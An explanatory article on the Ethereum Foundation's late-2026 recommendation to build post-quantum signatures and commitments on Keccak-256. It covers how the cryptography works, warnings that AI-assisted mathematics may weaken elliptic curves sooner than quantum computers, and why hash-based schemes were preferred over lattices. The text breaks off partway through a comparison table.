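# The Ethereum Foundation's choice of Keccak-256 for post-quantum and AI security

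## What the Ethereum Foundation recommended

On 24 November 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, recommended in a blog post that the network base its future cryptography on the hash function Keccak-256. A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short fixed-length fingerprint. Ethereum has used Keccak-256 since its launch in 2015, mostly to label accounts and keep records consistent. Under the recommendation, the network would also use it for signatures and data commitments. These currently rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

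Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that the researchers compared five candidates: Keccak-256, SHA-256 (also written SHA2-256), BLAKE2, BLAKE3, and the Foundation's earlier choice, Poseidon, together with its revision, Poseidon2. Keccak-256 is not the fastest, but the researchers preferred it mainly for its long record of public scrutiny and because Ethereum's software already contains it.

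The recommendation also covers two close relatives of Keccak-256. According to Cryptured's *Ethereum Foundation backs Keccak for post-quantum work* (2026), the design uses Keccak-duplex inside proofs and SHAKE256 to generate random-looking bits and derive keys. None of this is yet a signature scheme that users could switch to. Cryptured describes the post as a design direction, and its publication changed nothing on the live network. A Foundation overview from the day before lists early specifications and a first test network for the consensus part of the work.

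### How Ethereum is put together

Ethereum is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, without a central operator. Its currency is ether. An account's owner spends the ether in it by sending the network a signed instruction called a transaction. The ledger also stores programs known as smart contracts, which can hold ether and run when a transaction calls them.

A computer that takes part in the Ethereum network is called a node, and the software it runs is called a client. Each node needs two clients. The execution client carries out transactions and maintains the state, which is the current record of every balance and contract. The consensus client follows the voting that decides the next block of transactions. Developers therefore refer to an execution layer and a consensus layer.

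Validators cast the votes. A validator locks up at least 32 ether as a deposit and forfeits part of it for certain kinds of cheating, such as signing two conflicting blocks. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, and each one votes about every six and a half minutes, so nodes must check a very large number of signatures. The computation needed to check them shapes much of the post-quantum design.

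Many people use Ethereum indirectly, through separate networks called rollups. A rollup processes its own transactions cheaply and posts the data to Ethereum in bulk, so outsiders can verify what it did. The data travels in blobs, packages of about 131,000 bytes that nodes keep for roughly 18 days, then delete. The Foundation's post-quantum plans treat blobs as a data layer, alongside the execution and consensus layers.

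### Who recommends and who decides

*Post-Quantum Ethereum*, a page of plans and answers written by the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team in early 2026, describes the Foundation as a steward with no central authority over the network. The Foundation does not set the direction of the protocol, the rules that all clients follow. Those decisions come from open processes, chiefly All Core Devs, a series of public calls in which client developers and researchers settle the contents of each upgrade. An upgrade takes effect only if the people who run nodes install the new software.

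The Foundation still has considerable influence because it pays researchers, writes specifications and funds outside work. On 6 December 2026 it announced that it was directing resources towards a faster move to hash-based cryptography, even "at the expense of progress on other roadmaps or internal initiatives" (Torpey, 2026, *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*). The announcement commits only the Foundation's own staff and money.

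Ethlabs is separate from the Foundation. According to The Defiant's *Five Former EF Researchers Launch Ethlabs, an Independent Non-Profit R&D Lab*, five former Foundation researchers set it up in June 2026: Ansgar Dietrichs, Barnabé Monnot, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, Josh Rudolf and Julian Ma. Its backers are Bitmine and SharpLink, two companies with large holdings of ether, and Joe Lubin, who founded the Ethereum software company Consensys. The Block's *Bitmine, SharpLink and Joe Lubin back Ethlabs nonprofit* contrasts this arrangement with the Foundation's historical role as the network's main backer and coordinator of research. Ma has since argued that AI is a more urgent reason than quantum computing to replace the present cryptography.

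On 11 November, about two weeks before the Foundation's post, Ethlabs published a proposal named pqai27 to make this replacement Ethereum's priority for 2027. According to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of the proposal, Ethlabs withdrew its own "quick slots" feature from a coming upgrade to free its staff for the work. It could only advise the core developers to reconsider another feature, which would help stop block producers from censoring transactions, because any one group has limited power over Ethereum.

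The client teams write the software that nodes run, so they would have to build whatever the developers agree on. Several teams maintain rival clients that follow the same rules, so a bug in one does not necessarily stop the whole network. As of April 2026, more than ten teams, including Lighthouse and Grandine, were joining weekly post-quantum tests, according to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, a guide on the project's public website. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reported that in late November Consensys was preparing its consensus client, Teku, and its execution client, Besu, for post-quantum security while developers still debated the technical path.

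### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

Keccak-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 1c8aff95, and anyone who runs the function on that word gets the same result. Keccak-256 is closely related to the American standard SHA3-256, but it pads its input differently, so their outputs do not match. For an empty input, the Keccak-256 fingerprint begins c5d24601 and the SHA3-256 fingerprint begins a7ffc6f8.

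Cryptographers require three properties of a hash function, which are easy to illustrate with a bad one. For example, a function could give each letter its place in the alphabet, add up those numbers and keep the last two digits of the total. The word "cat" would then have the hash 3 + 1 + 20 = 24.

- Preimage resistance means that someone who has only a fingerprint cannot feasibly find an input that produces it. The toy function fails: for the fingerprint 24, the single letter "x" will do.
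- Second-preimage resistance means that someone who has an input cannot feasibly find a different input with the same fingerprint. Here too the toy function fails, because "act" has the same fingerprint as "cat".
- Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a fingerprint, even with a free choice of both. In the toy function "ab" and "c" both give 3.

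Such pairs must exist for every hash function, since there are more possible inputs than fingerprints, so security depends on how hard they are to find. If a 256-bit function has no weakness, an attacker can only try inputs, and needs about 2^256 attempts to find a preimage or a second preimage. A collision takes about 2^128 attempts, because each new fingerprint can match any of the earlier ones. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Even 2^128, a 39-digit number, is far more attempts than any computer could make.

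A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret approved a particular message. The signer first generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, then uses the private key to sign the message. Anyone can check the signature against the message and the public key, but nobody should be able to produce a valid one without the private key. On Ethereum, a valid signature is all that is needed to move money from an account, so a forged signature would work just as a real one does, and the owner would have no bank to appeal to.

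A commitment is a short value that binds its maker to some data without containing all of it. The simplest kind is a hash. A person can publish a document's hash today and the document next month, and readers can check that the two match. This works only if the hash function is collision-resistant, because someone who knew two documents with the same hash could choose later which one to reveal. More elaborate commitments let their maker prove a fact about one piece of the data without providing the rest.

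A SNARK is a short proof that somebody carried out a long computation correctly. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, but making it usually takes more. One intended use at Ethereum is to replace thousands of signature checks with one proof that all the signatures are valid. The Foundation's researchers are building leanVM, a minimal virtual machine that produces proofs, for this purpose. As of August 2026, leanVM had not reached the live network, according to CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum Foundation Drops Poseidon Hash Function in Post-Quantum Shift*.

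### The cryptography in use today

Ethereum already relies on both kinds of mathematics, elliptic curves for signatures and blob commitments and hash functions for most of its record-keeping.

| Where | Method today | What it does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | ECDSA signatures | Authorises transactions | The elliptic curve secp256k1 |
| Validators | BLS signatures | Signs votes and merges many signatures into one | The elliptic curve BLS12-381 |
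| Blobs | KZG commitments | Ties a short value to a blob and proves facts about parts of it | The elliptic curve BLS12-381 |
| Addresses and execution-layer state | Keccak-256 | Derives account addresses and fingerprints the state | A hash function |
| Consensus-layer records | SHA-256 | Fingerprints validator and block records | A hash function |

The planned upgrade would replace ECDSA, BLS and KZG, as EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) also notes. The Foundation's researchers would eventually also like to replace SHA-256 for hashing consensus-layer records. This would leave Ethereum with fewer hash functions to maintain, though SHA-256 is not at risk.

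In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points that satisfy an equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. For secp256k1 the equation is y² = x³ + 7, with arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number. A private key is a secret whole number k. The public key is the point K = kG, the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point G.

Computing K from k is quick because a computer can use repeated doubling. To reach 13G, it computes 2G, 4G and 8G, then adds 8G + 4G + G. A 78-digit key takes a few hundred such steps. Computing k from K is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best published method for ordinary computers needs around 2^128 steps on this curve. Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, would solve it efficiently on a large enough quantum computer. An attacker with such a machine could compute the private key from the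 public key and sign anything with it.

Hashing already partly protects some accounts. An Ethereum address is part of the Keccak-256 hash of the public key, so an account that has only ever received ether has not revealed the key itself. The first outgoing transaction exposes the key, and the account's security then depends on the elliptic curve alone.

To create a BLS signature, a validator turns the message into a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies that point by the private key. Since points can be added, a thousand signatures on the same message add up to one signature, and the sum of the thousand public keys verifies it. Verification also requires a pairing, an operation on the curve that can compare products of secret numbers without revealing them. Hash-based signatures can't be added in a comparable way, which is why there is interest in SNARKs.

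KZG commitments, named after the cryptographers Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, also rely on pairings. The method treats the 4,096 numbers in a blob as values of a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, and condenses the polynomial into one 48-byte curve point. A short proof can then show the polynomial's value at a chosen position. Nodes can use these proofs to check samples of the data instead of downloading every blob in full.

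An efficient way of recovering k from kG on the relevant curve would therefore defeat all three methods. Hash functions have no hidden number like k for Shor's algorithm to recover. According to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, quantum computers weaken hash functions but do not break them.

In early December 2026, the curves' safety against ordinary computers came into dispute. On 6 December the Foundation warned that present-day computers could attack BN254, a different curve that privacy applications such as Tornado Cash use in their proofs. It said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The same day, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called BLS12-381 "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach". Torpey notes that Buterin relied on rumours of undisclosed findings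 at AI companies, and no published attack supports the claim. If the rumours are right, validator signatures and blob commitments have less time than a schedule built around quantum computers allows.

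## Why AI was called a more urgent threat than quantum computing

Ethereum's researchers first planned to replace elliptic curves because of quantum computers. In autumn 2026, some began to argue that AI could force the change sooner. In October, Vitalik Buterin warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and encrypted communications, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026). By early December, AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, and the argument had spread well beyond Ethereum.

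### The quantum threat

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A few hundred qubits can represent a combination of more numbers than anyone could list. Reading them returns only one of those numbers, so the machine cannot find a private key just by trying every key at once. It is faster than an ordinary computer only on problems where someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel out.

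The mathematician Peter Shor found a pattern in elliptic curves that a quantum computer can exploit. Sums of multiples of the starting point G and the public key K repeat regularly, with a spacing that depends on the private key k. Shor's algorithm extracts this spacing from the pattern as a whole, and the number of steps it needs grows only as roughly the cube of the key's length.

Longer keys would therefore be a poor defence. Going from 256-bit to 512-bit keys would increase the work for the best non-quantum attack from about 2^128 steps to about 2^256, but Shor's algorithm would need only about eight times as much computation. The underlying mathematics has to change instead. According to ethereum.org's page on *quantum resistance*, this applies to Ethereum's signatures and blob commitments, and to the proof systems that rollups and other applications use.

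In March 2026, Google Quantum AI estimated that about 1,200 logical qubits would be enough to attack a 256-bit elliptic curve. Physical qubits make errors far too often for long calculations, so engineers combine many of them into each reliable logical qubit and keep correcting the errors. Google estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits in total. Its Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105, and IBM's Condor chip of 2023 has 1,121. Even Condor would need more than 400 times as many qubits, and they would also have to be more accurate.

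The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team took a similar view in early 2026. It did not think a quantum computer able to break this cryptography was imminent, but it expected the migration to take years and wanted to start well before one arrived. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the US government also allowed years for the change. An executive order of June 2026 gave organisations until 2031 to move the digital signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum methods.

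An adversary can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, says this matters most for information that must stay secret for a long time, and less for a short-lived check such as signing in to a website. An Ethereum signature also checks identity, but waiting to replace it is riskier because the key behind it may control the same account for decades. Once an account has sent a transaction, its public key stays on the ledger for anyone to copy. An attacker who got a quantum computer in 2035, for example, could target any exposed account whose owner had not moved to a new signature scheme.

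### What Ma, the Foundation and Drake said

Julian Ma of Ethlabs gave the plainest reason for putting AI first, telling Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, that quantum computers lie ahead, while "AI is here today". Ma was comparing when the two threats arrive, not claiming that AI has broken Ethereum's curves or that it would do more damage than a quantum computer if it did.

Cryptographers already know a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, but no quantum computer is yet powerful enough to run it. AI might find an attack that runs on existing computers, though such an attack may not exist. Nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve problem is hard for ordinary computers, and nobody has published a fast way to solve it, so a better AI mathematician might find one soon or never. Progress in quantum computing is also easier to track, because companies announce their chips and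 publish their error rates. A mathematical discovery could come without warning, and if the attack ran on ordinary computers, whoever found it could use it immediately and in secret.

The Foundation's announcement of 23 November was broader than Ma's remark. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), another machine-written summary, the Foundation made protection against quantum computers and AI its highest development priority and doubled its protocol security team. It cited two advances in AI: programs that find vulnerabilities in working software, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The summary does not rank AI above quantum computing. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026), the Foundation again described its research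 as a response to both threats.

On 2 December, EconoTimes reported that Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, thought AI could expose weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months, without a quantum computer. Drake was most concerned about algebraic cryptography, which includes elliptic curves, lattices and isogenies. These methods depend on numbers or points that follow mathematical rules, such as the rule for adding two points on a curve, and a mathematician may be able to exploit those same rules. Drake named RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as the first major target, followed by discrete-logarithm systems, including elliptic curves.

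Anthropic's new research on lattices prompted the warning, though it had no practical use as an attack. EconoTimes reported in its headline that AI could weaken cryptography "within months" and noted beneath it that the reported result was not practical today. Both statements were accurate, but the first was Drake's forecast and the second described what the research had actually found.

"Weaken" also covers a very wide range. Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Drake offered a rough scale:

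| Security | Steps for the attacker | Drake's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | About 3 × 10^38 | Where current curves stand |
| 100 bits | About 10^30 | Still beyond a nation-state |
| 80 bits | About 10^24 | Possibly within a nation-state's reach |
| 60 bits | About 10^18 | Within reach of a large cluster of graphics processors |

On this scale, a method 250 million times faster than today's best would leave the curves with about 100 bits of security, and every account would still be safe. It would also be one of the largest discoveries in the history of the field, and many cryptographers would call the curves broken, because they consider a scheme broken once an attack beats the security its designers claimed, even if the attack would take too much computation to carry out.

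Drake thought that a responsible discoverer could show that a break was possible without revealing the method. He estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the unreleased frontier systems by about nine months. He thought this gap could give networks time to migrate before the method spread. But Ethereum expects to need much longer. According to Basis Desk, the Foundation's internal target is 2029, and Drake has proposed December 2028. The delay would help a network that had nearly finished migrating, but not one that was waiting for proof of a break before starting. Drake's advice was to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode".

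### New mathematics and new bugs

AI could threaten Ethereum in two ways, and the hash-based design addresses only one. The pqai27 proposal had already made this distinction in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026), Ethlabs argued that AI could speed up cryptanalysis and that software weaknesses were a separate problem.

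The first danger is that AI could find weaknesses in the mathematics behind a cryptographic scheme. Estimates of a scheme's security depend on the best attack anyone has found, and so partly on how much skilled effort has gone into the search. AI could add a great deal of effort very quickly. Persichetti called it "just a huge accelerator", able to reach an improvement that might otherwise take human researchers years. Hash-based signatures offer less mathematical structure to attack because they don't use the algebra of elliptic curves and depend mainly on the hash function. The Foundation also argued that switching to them would add no untested assumption, since Ethereum already depends on hash functions.

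The second danger is to the code. A program can contain a mistake even if the cryptographic scheme it implements is sound. For example, a signature checker might skip one comparison when a message has an unusual length. An attacker who noticed this could forge a signature without learning anything about the private key or the hash function.

Kanchan Kaur, protocol lead at Consensys, wrote that the team behind the consensus client Teku handles roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and that the number has already climbed sharply as AI has become better at finding flaws. EconoTimes did not give the new total. A report may not describe a real vulnerability, but someone has to read it to find out. The engineers who read these reports also review code, run tests and prepare upgrades, and Consensys thinks the combined workload could lead to mistakes.

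More reports of flaws can still improve security. Once Teku's developers fix a flaw that AI has found, which may have been there for years, attackers can no longer use it. The danger comes from flaws that attackers find before the developers do, or while the reports are still waiting in a queue.

Replacing the cryptography would add to this second risk, at least for a while. The existing signature software has run for years with large sums at stake, giving many people a reason to look for faults. The hash-based signatures, leanVM and the new commitments would all start without that history. A fault in leanVM could be especially serious because each proof would cover thousands of signatures, and a node that accepted a false proof would accept all of them. The Foundation described the transition as more complex than the Merge, the September 2022 upgrade that replaced mining with validators.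 Much of the work lies outside the core software, in wallets, staking pools and smart contracts that other people maintain.

Drake said every implementation would receive end-to-end formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This would rule out the skipped comparison in the example above if the specification required that comparison. It would not catch an error in the specification itself, or protect a wallet that nobody had verified. The larger security team is another response to the same problem.

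In October, Changpeng Zhao (CZ), co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, raised a third kind of attack: phishing, in which an attacker poses as somebody the victim trusts. He said that AI would not break Bitcoin's cryptography, but that leaked data was feeding phishing (Francis, 2026, *Bitcoin News*). If the victim approves a payment to the attacker, the signature is genuine, and Ethereum will accept it whether the signature scheme uses elliptic curves or Keccak-256.

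### What the public evidence shows

The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known example of what AI can now do in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years before an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. The result shows that a famous problem is no longer safe from AI merely because generations of experts have failed to solve it. Confidence in elliptic-curve cryptography rests largely on the same kind of evidence, decades of failed attempts to find better attacks.

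However, the proof does not help expose a private key. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and an attacker could always have acted as though it were true. Proving a true statement is also different from finding a fast way to solve the elliptic-curve problem, which may not exist. If the problem is hard, no amount of mathematical ability will let an ordinary computer solve it easily.

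More direct evidence came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. The agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use", and connected these to the newest models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems. In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

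The NSA used stronger language in a separate notice that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that the news agency Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They need not conflict, since a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. But the difference in tone meant readers could quote either one, and some coverage made stronger claims than both. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, began by attributing to the government the view that AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption behind all of modern life, although the agencies had written of "some cryptography".

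Eight technology companies backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum standards: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their support shows that large firms with cryptographic expertise considered the advice sound, but it is weaker as independent confirmation of the discoveries, because two of the eight had made them. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said the agencies had been referring to their work. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency.

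These statements are the strongest support for Ma's argument. AI has found weaknesses in the mathematics of systems that people use, rather than in their code. Two companies reached such findings separately, so this was not one laboratory's luck. Both acted on what they knew by bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum encryption. According to The Rupture Brief, each had expected the switch to take several more years and has now moved it to the first half of 2027.

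But outsiders cannot tell what the findings mean for Ethereum. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the work and said they would not publish their methods. NIST's short statement of 3 December did not supply these details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that NIST's stated confidence in the post-quantum standards seemed to concern only Anthropic's published research on lattices, which is separate from the undisclosed findings. NIST did tell organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten.

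The Foundation's warning of 6 December about the curve BN254 concerns Ethereum more directly, but it also gave little detail. *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Drake and fellow researcher Antonio Sanso, who wrote the warning, did not estimate how much protection the curve had left or when an attack might come. Their instructions suggested concern but no emergency. They said that users of Tornado Cash should "calmly withdraw their funds in the coming weeks" and that rollups and bridges that rely on BN254 should review their security.

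In 2016, without any help from AI, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published an improved mathematical method that led cryptographers to lower their estimate of the BN254 curve's strength from 128 bits to roughly 100. This put no money at risk, but many new projects chose stronger curves, and Ethereum later adopted BLS12-381 for its validators. Designers usually hear about a better attack while it is still impractical and have years to respond. Ma and Drake are worried that AI could shorten those years.

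### Calls for calm

Many security experts thought the reaction to the agencies' statement was out of proportion. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advice and described the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Other experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. They spoke before OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed finding mathematical weaknesses. The confirmation makes the warning harder to dismiss, but the companies agreed with the sceptics that the public faced no immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took their statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent.

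Some of the objections answered a claim that Ma did not make. According to Matishak and Martin, critics responded to Anthropic's lattice research by saying that quantum computers were still years from use outside laboratories and that RSA was unaffected. The first point is a good answer to anyone who expects a quantum attack next year, but Ma's argument depends on quantum computers being some way off. The NSA's guidance does not settle the matter either. The agency told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods not approved for use there, but it did not say that anyone had broken them.

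Cryptocurrency traders reacted without waiting for details. On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted advice that went further than the agencies' had. Bitcoin then fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to near $50,900 the next morning (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). The fall is evidence of what traders feared, but most of them knew no more about the findings than anyone else.

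Industry leaders disagreed on how worried to be. *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026) reported that Brian Armstrong, the exchange's chief executive, published a staff memo on 3 December declaring an internal "Code Red" to speed up post-quantum work. Zhao had been more relaxed about the mathematics. In *Binance Founder CZ Makes Shocking Claim About AI Hacking* (Ishtiaque, 2026), he warned that no wallet was completely safe and that AI could intensify security threats without breaking blockchain cryptography. He said this in October, so he was not replying to the agencies or the two AI companies. His point about everyday attacks still stands, but his confidence in the cryptography is harder to share now that AI has found weaknesses in some systems, even though nobody has publicly tied them to Bitcoin or Ethereum.

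Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns more bitcoin than any other listed company, argued in December 2025 that quantum computers would make Bitcoin stronger, because the network would upgrade and owners would move their active coins to safer addresses. This assumes that the upgrade comes before an attack is possible. A quantum computer that is several years away leaves time for that, but an unexpected mathematical discovery might not.

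Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian feared a rushed version of the Y2K effort, in which organisations spent years finding and fixing software that could not handle the year 2000. He argued that a hurried migration would be more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems down. If Ethereum's developers cut short the testing of leanVM or the new signatures because they fear a mathematical attack, they may release the kind of bug that AI is already good at finding.

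## Why hash-based and not lattice-based cryptography

Ethereum's researchers had to choose a kind of cryptography before they could choose a hash function. The main alternative to hash-based signatures was lattice-based cryptography, which produces smaller signatures and already has wide support in web browsers for encryption. The case for hashes is strong, but it depends partly on a judgement about which mathematics will best resist attackers who use AI.

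### The five families

Cryptographers group post-quantum signature schemes by the problem a forger would have to solve. Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, a proposal for Ethereum's validators, name five main families:

- Hash-based: the forger must reverse a hash function or find inputs with matching outputs. Public keys are tiny and signatures are large.
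- Lattice-based: the forger must find particular points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Keys and signatures are of moderate size.
- Code-based: the forger must remove errors from data protected by an error-correcting code that looks random. The idea dates from 1978 and has so far suited encryption better than signatures.
- Multivariate: the forger must solve a large system of quadratic equations. Signatures can be as short as about 100 bytes, but public keys often run to tens of thousands.
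- Isogeny-based: the forger must find a hidden map between two elliptic curves. This is a different problem from the one that Shor's algorithm solves. Keys and signatures are short, but the computation is comparatively slow.

In 2022, researchers broke schemes from two of these families. Ward Beullens showed that an attacker could recover a key for Rainbow, a multivariate signature scheme, in a weekend on a laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru then broke SIKE, an isogeny-based method for agreeing on encryption keys, in about an hour on one processor core. Both schemes had been through years of review in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. The attacks relied on features specific to those schemes, and other schemes in both families survived.

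NIST has published a lattice-based signature standard, ML-DSA (developed from Dilithium), and a hash-based one, SLH-DSA (developed from SPHINCS+). It also selected a second lattice-based scheme, Falcon, for standardisation as FN-DSA.

### What a lattice scheme relies on

Most of the lattice schemes in this debate depend on learning with errors (LWE) or a close relative of it. In a small example, the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The key's owner publishes an equation for 2 times the first number plus 7 times the second. The exact total is 41, which wraps around to 7, but the owner adds an error of 1 and publishes 8.

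If the answers were exact, two such equations would be enough to find both secret numbers with school algebra. The small errors prevent this because each step of the algebra multiplies them, and with hundreds of unknowns they soon hide the answer. The possible sets of exact answers form a regular grid, called a lattice. Each set of published answers lies close to one point on the grid, so finding the secret means finding that point.

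In an unstructured lattice, the owner picks every multiplier in the equations at random, so 256 equations in 256 unknowns need 65,536 multipliers. A structured lattice needs only 256, because each equation reuses the multipliers of the one before, shifted by one place, with the sign flipped on the multiplier that wraps around. Cryptographers call a lattice built from a few such blocks a module lattice, and the corresponding problem Module-LWE.

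The repetition in structured lattices makes keys much smaller. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that uses unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM, NIST's structured-lattice encryption standard. ML-DSA and Falcon also use structured lattices.

### Fewer ways to fail

Signature software normally hashes a message before signing it, because messages vary in length and the signing algorithm needs a fixed-size input. If someone finds two messages with the same hash, a signature on one may also be valid for the other. Practical signature schemes therefore need a secure hash function, whatever else they use. The security of a hash-based scheme depends almost entirely on that function, whereas a lattice-based scheme also fails if someone solves the lattice problem.

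The lattice-based signature schemes ML-DSA and Falcon both use SHAKE, a close relative of Keccak-256, to process messages. A severe enough break of the Keccak design would harm them too, so Ethereum would still have to trust a hash function if it chose lattices.

Hash-based signatures also have a theoretical advantage. In 1990 John Rompel proved that any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, is enough to build a secure signature scheme. No signature scheme can be secure unless one-way functions exist, so in this sense hash-based signatures need the weakest assumption that any signature scheme can have. Each particular scheme still depends on the security of its own hash function.

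Coratger and colleagues also argue that hash-based signatures are simple to understand and implement. They write that choosing secure parameters is much harder for lattice signatures, and that the security proofs often use techniques whose implications against a quantum attacker are uncertain. Justin Drake, who later warned about AI and algebraic cryptography, was one of the proposal's five authors.

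The claim that hashes add few assumptions is true of the signatures but weaker for Ethereum's system as a whole. Nodes cannot add hash-based signatures together as they do BLS signatures, so the validator design also needs a SNARK to compress them. The planned proof system relies on a hash function too, but it also requires its own security analysis and a large body of new software. An attacker who could make leanVM accept a false proof would not need to break a hash, so the proof system still has to be shown to be as trustworthy as the signatures.

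### How much less structure is worth

The second argument for hashes is about algebraic structure, such as the rule for adding points on an elliptic curve, which BLS and Shor's algorithm both use. LWE has a looser version of this rule. Adding two published equations gives a third that is also nearly correct, with a somewhat larger error.

A good hash function has no useful rule of this kind. Changing one letter of the input gives an apparently unrelated output, and knowing the hashes of two messages doesn't help predict the hash of a third. Human and AI mathematicians therefore have less structure to exploit.

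A result from July 2026 fits this argument. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026) reported that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates still in NIST's search for additional signatures. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make its keys much easier to recover, and the model found such a symmetry. A hash function has no lattice symmetries to exploit in this way.

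However, the same announcement reported that Claude had also found a new way to attack weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES gets its security from repeated scrambling, as hash functions do, and is much closer to Keccak than to a lattice scheme. Neither result affected a system in use, and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher. But the attack shows that AI can make progress against a design with little algebraic structure.

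Hash functions have also failed before. Researchers found practical collisions in MD5 in 2004 and in SHA-1 in 2017, when each was in wide use. Both attacks exploited patterns in the scrambling itself and didn't need anything like the addition rule of an elliptic curve. Some hash functions also have more algebraic structure than others. Poseidon's designers deliberately gave it a simple algebraic form so that it would take less computation inside SNARKs.

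Nobody has proved that Keccak-256, or any other practical hash function, is infeasible to reverse. Lattices have better theory in one respect, because mathematicians have proved that anyone who can solve typical random examples of LWE can also solve the hardest cases of certain older lattice problems. If those older problems are hard, this rules out some ways that randomly chosen keys could be weak. Keccak has no comparable theorem, and confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks on the full function. It has less structure than lattices, which is a good reason, though not a guarantee, to expect attacks to keep failing. This matters especially for a network that may have no time to react to a surprise attack.

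### What lattices offer

The most visible advantage of lattice-based schemes is their smaller signatures. The table compares the smallest standard version of each post-quantum scheme with Ethereum's current signatures and the XMSS design for validators. The figures for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA come from NIST's standards FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, those for Falcon from its designers' specification, and those for BLS and XMSS from Coratger and colleagues.

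| Scheme | Family | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, as Ethereum uses it | Elliptic curve | 65 | 64 |
| BLS | Elliptic curve | 96 | 48 |
| Falcon-512 | Structured lattice | 666 | 897 |
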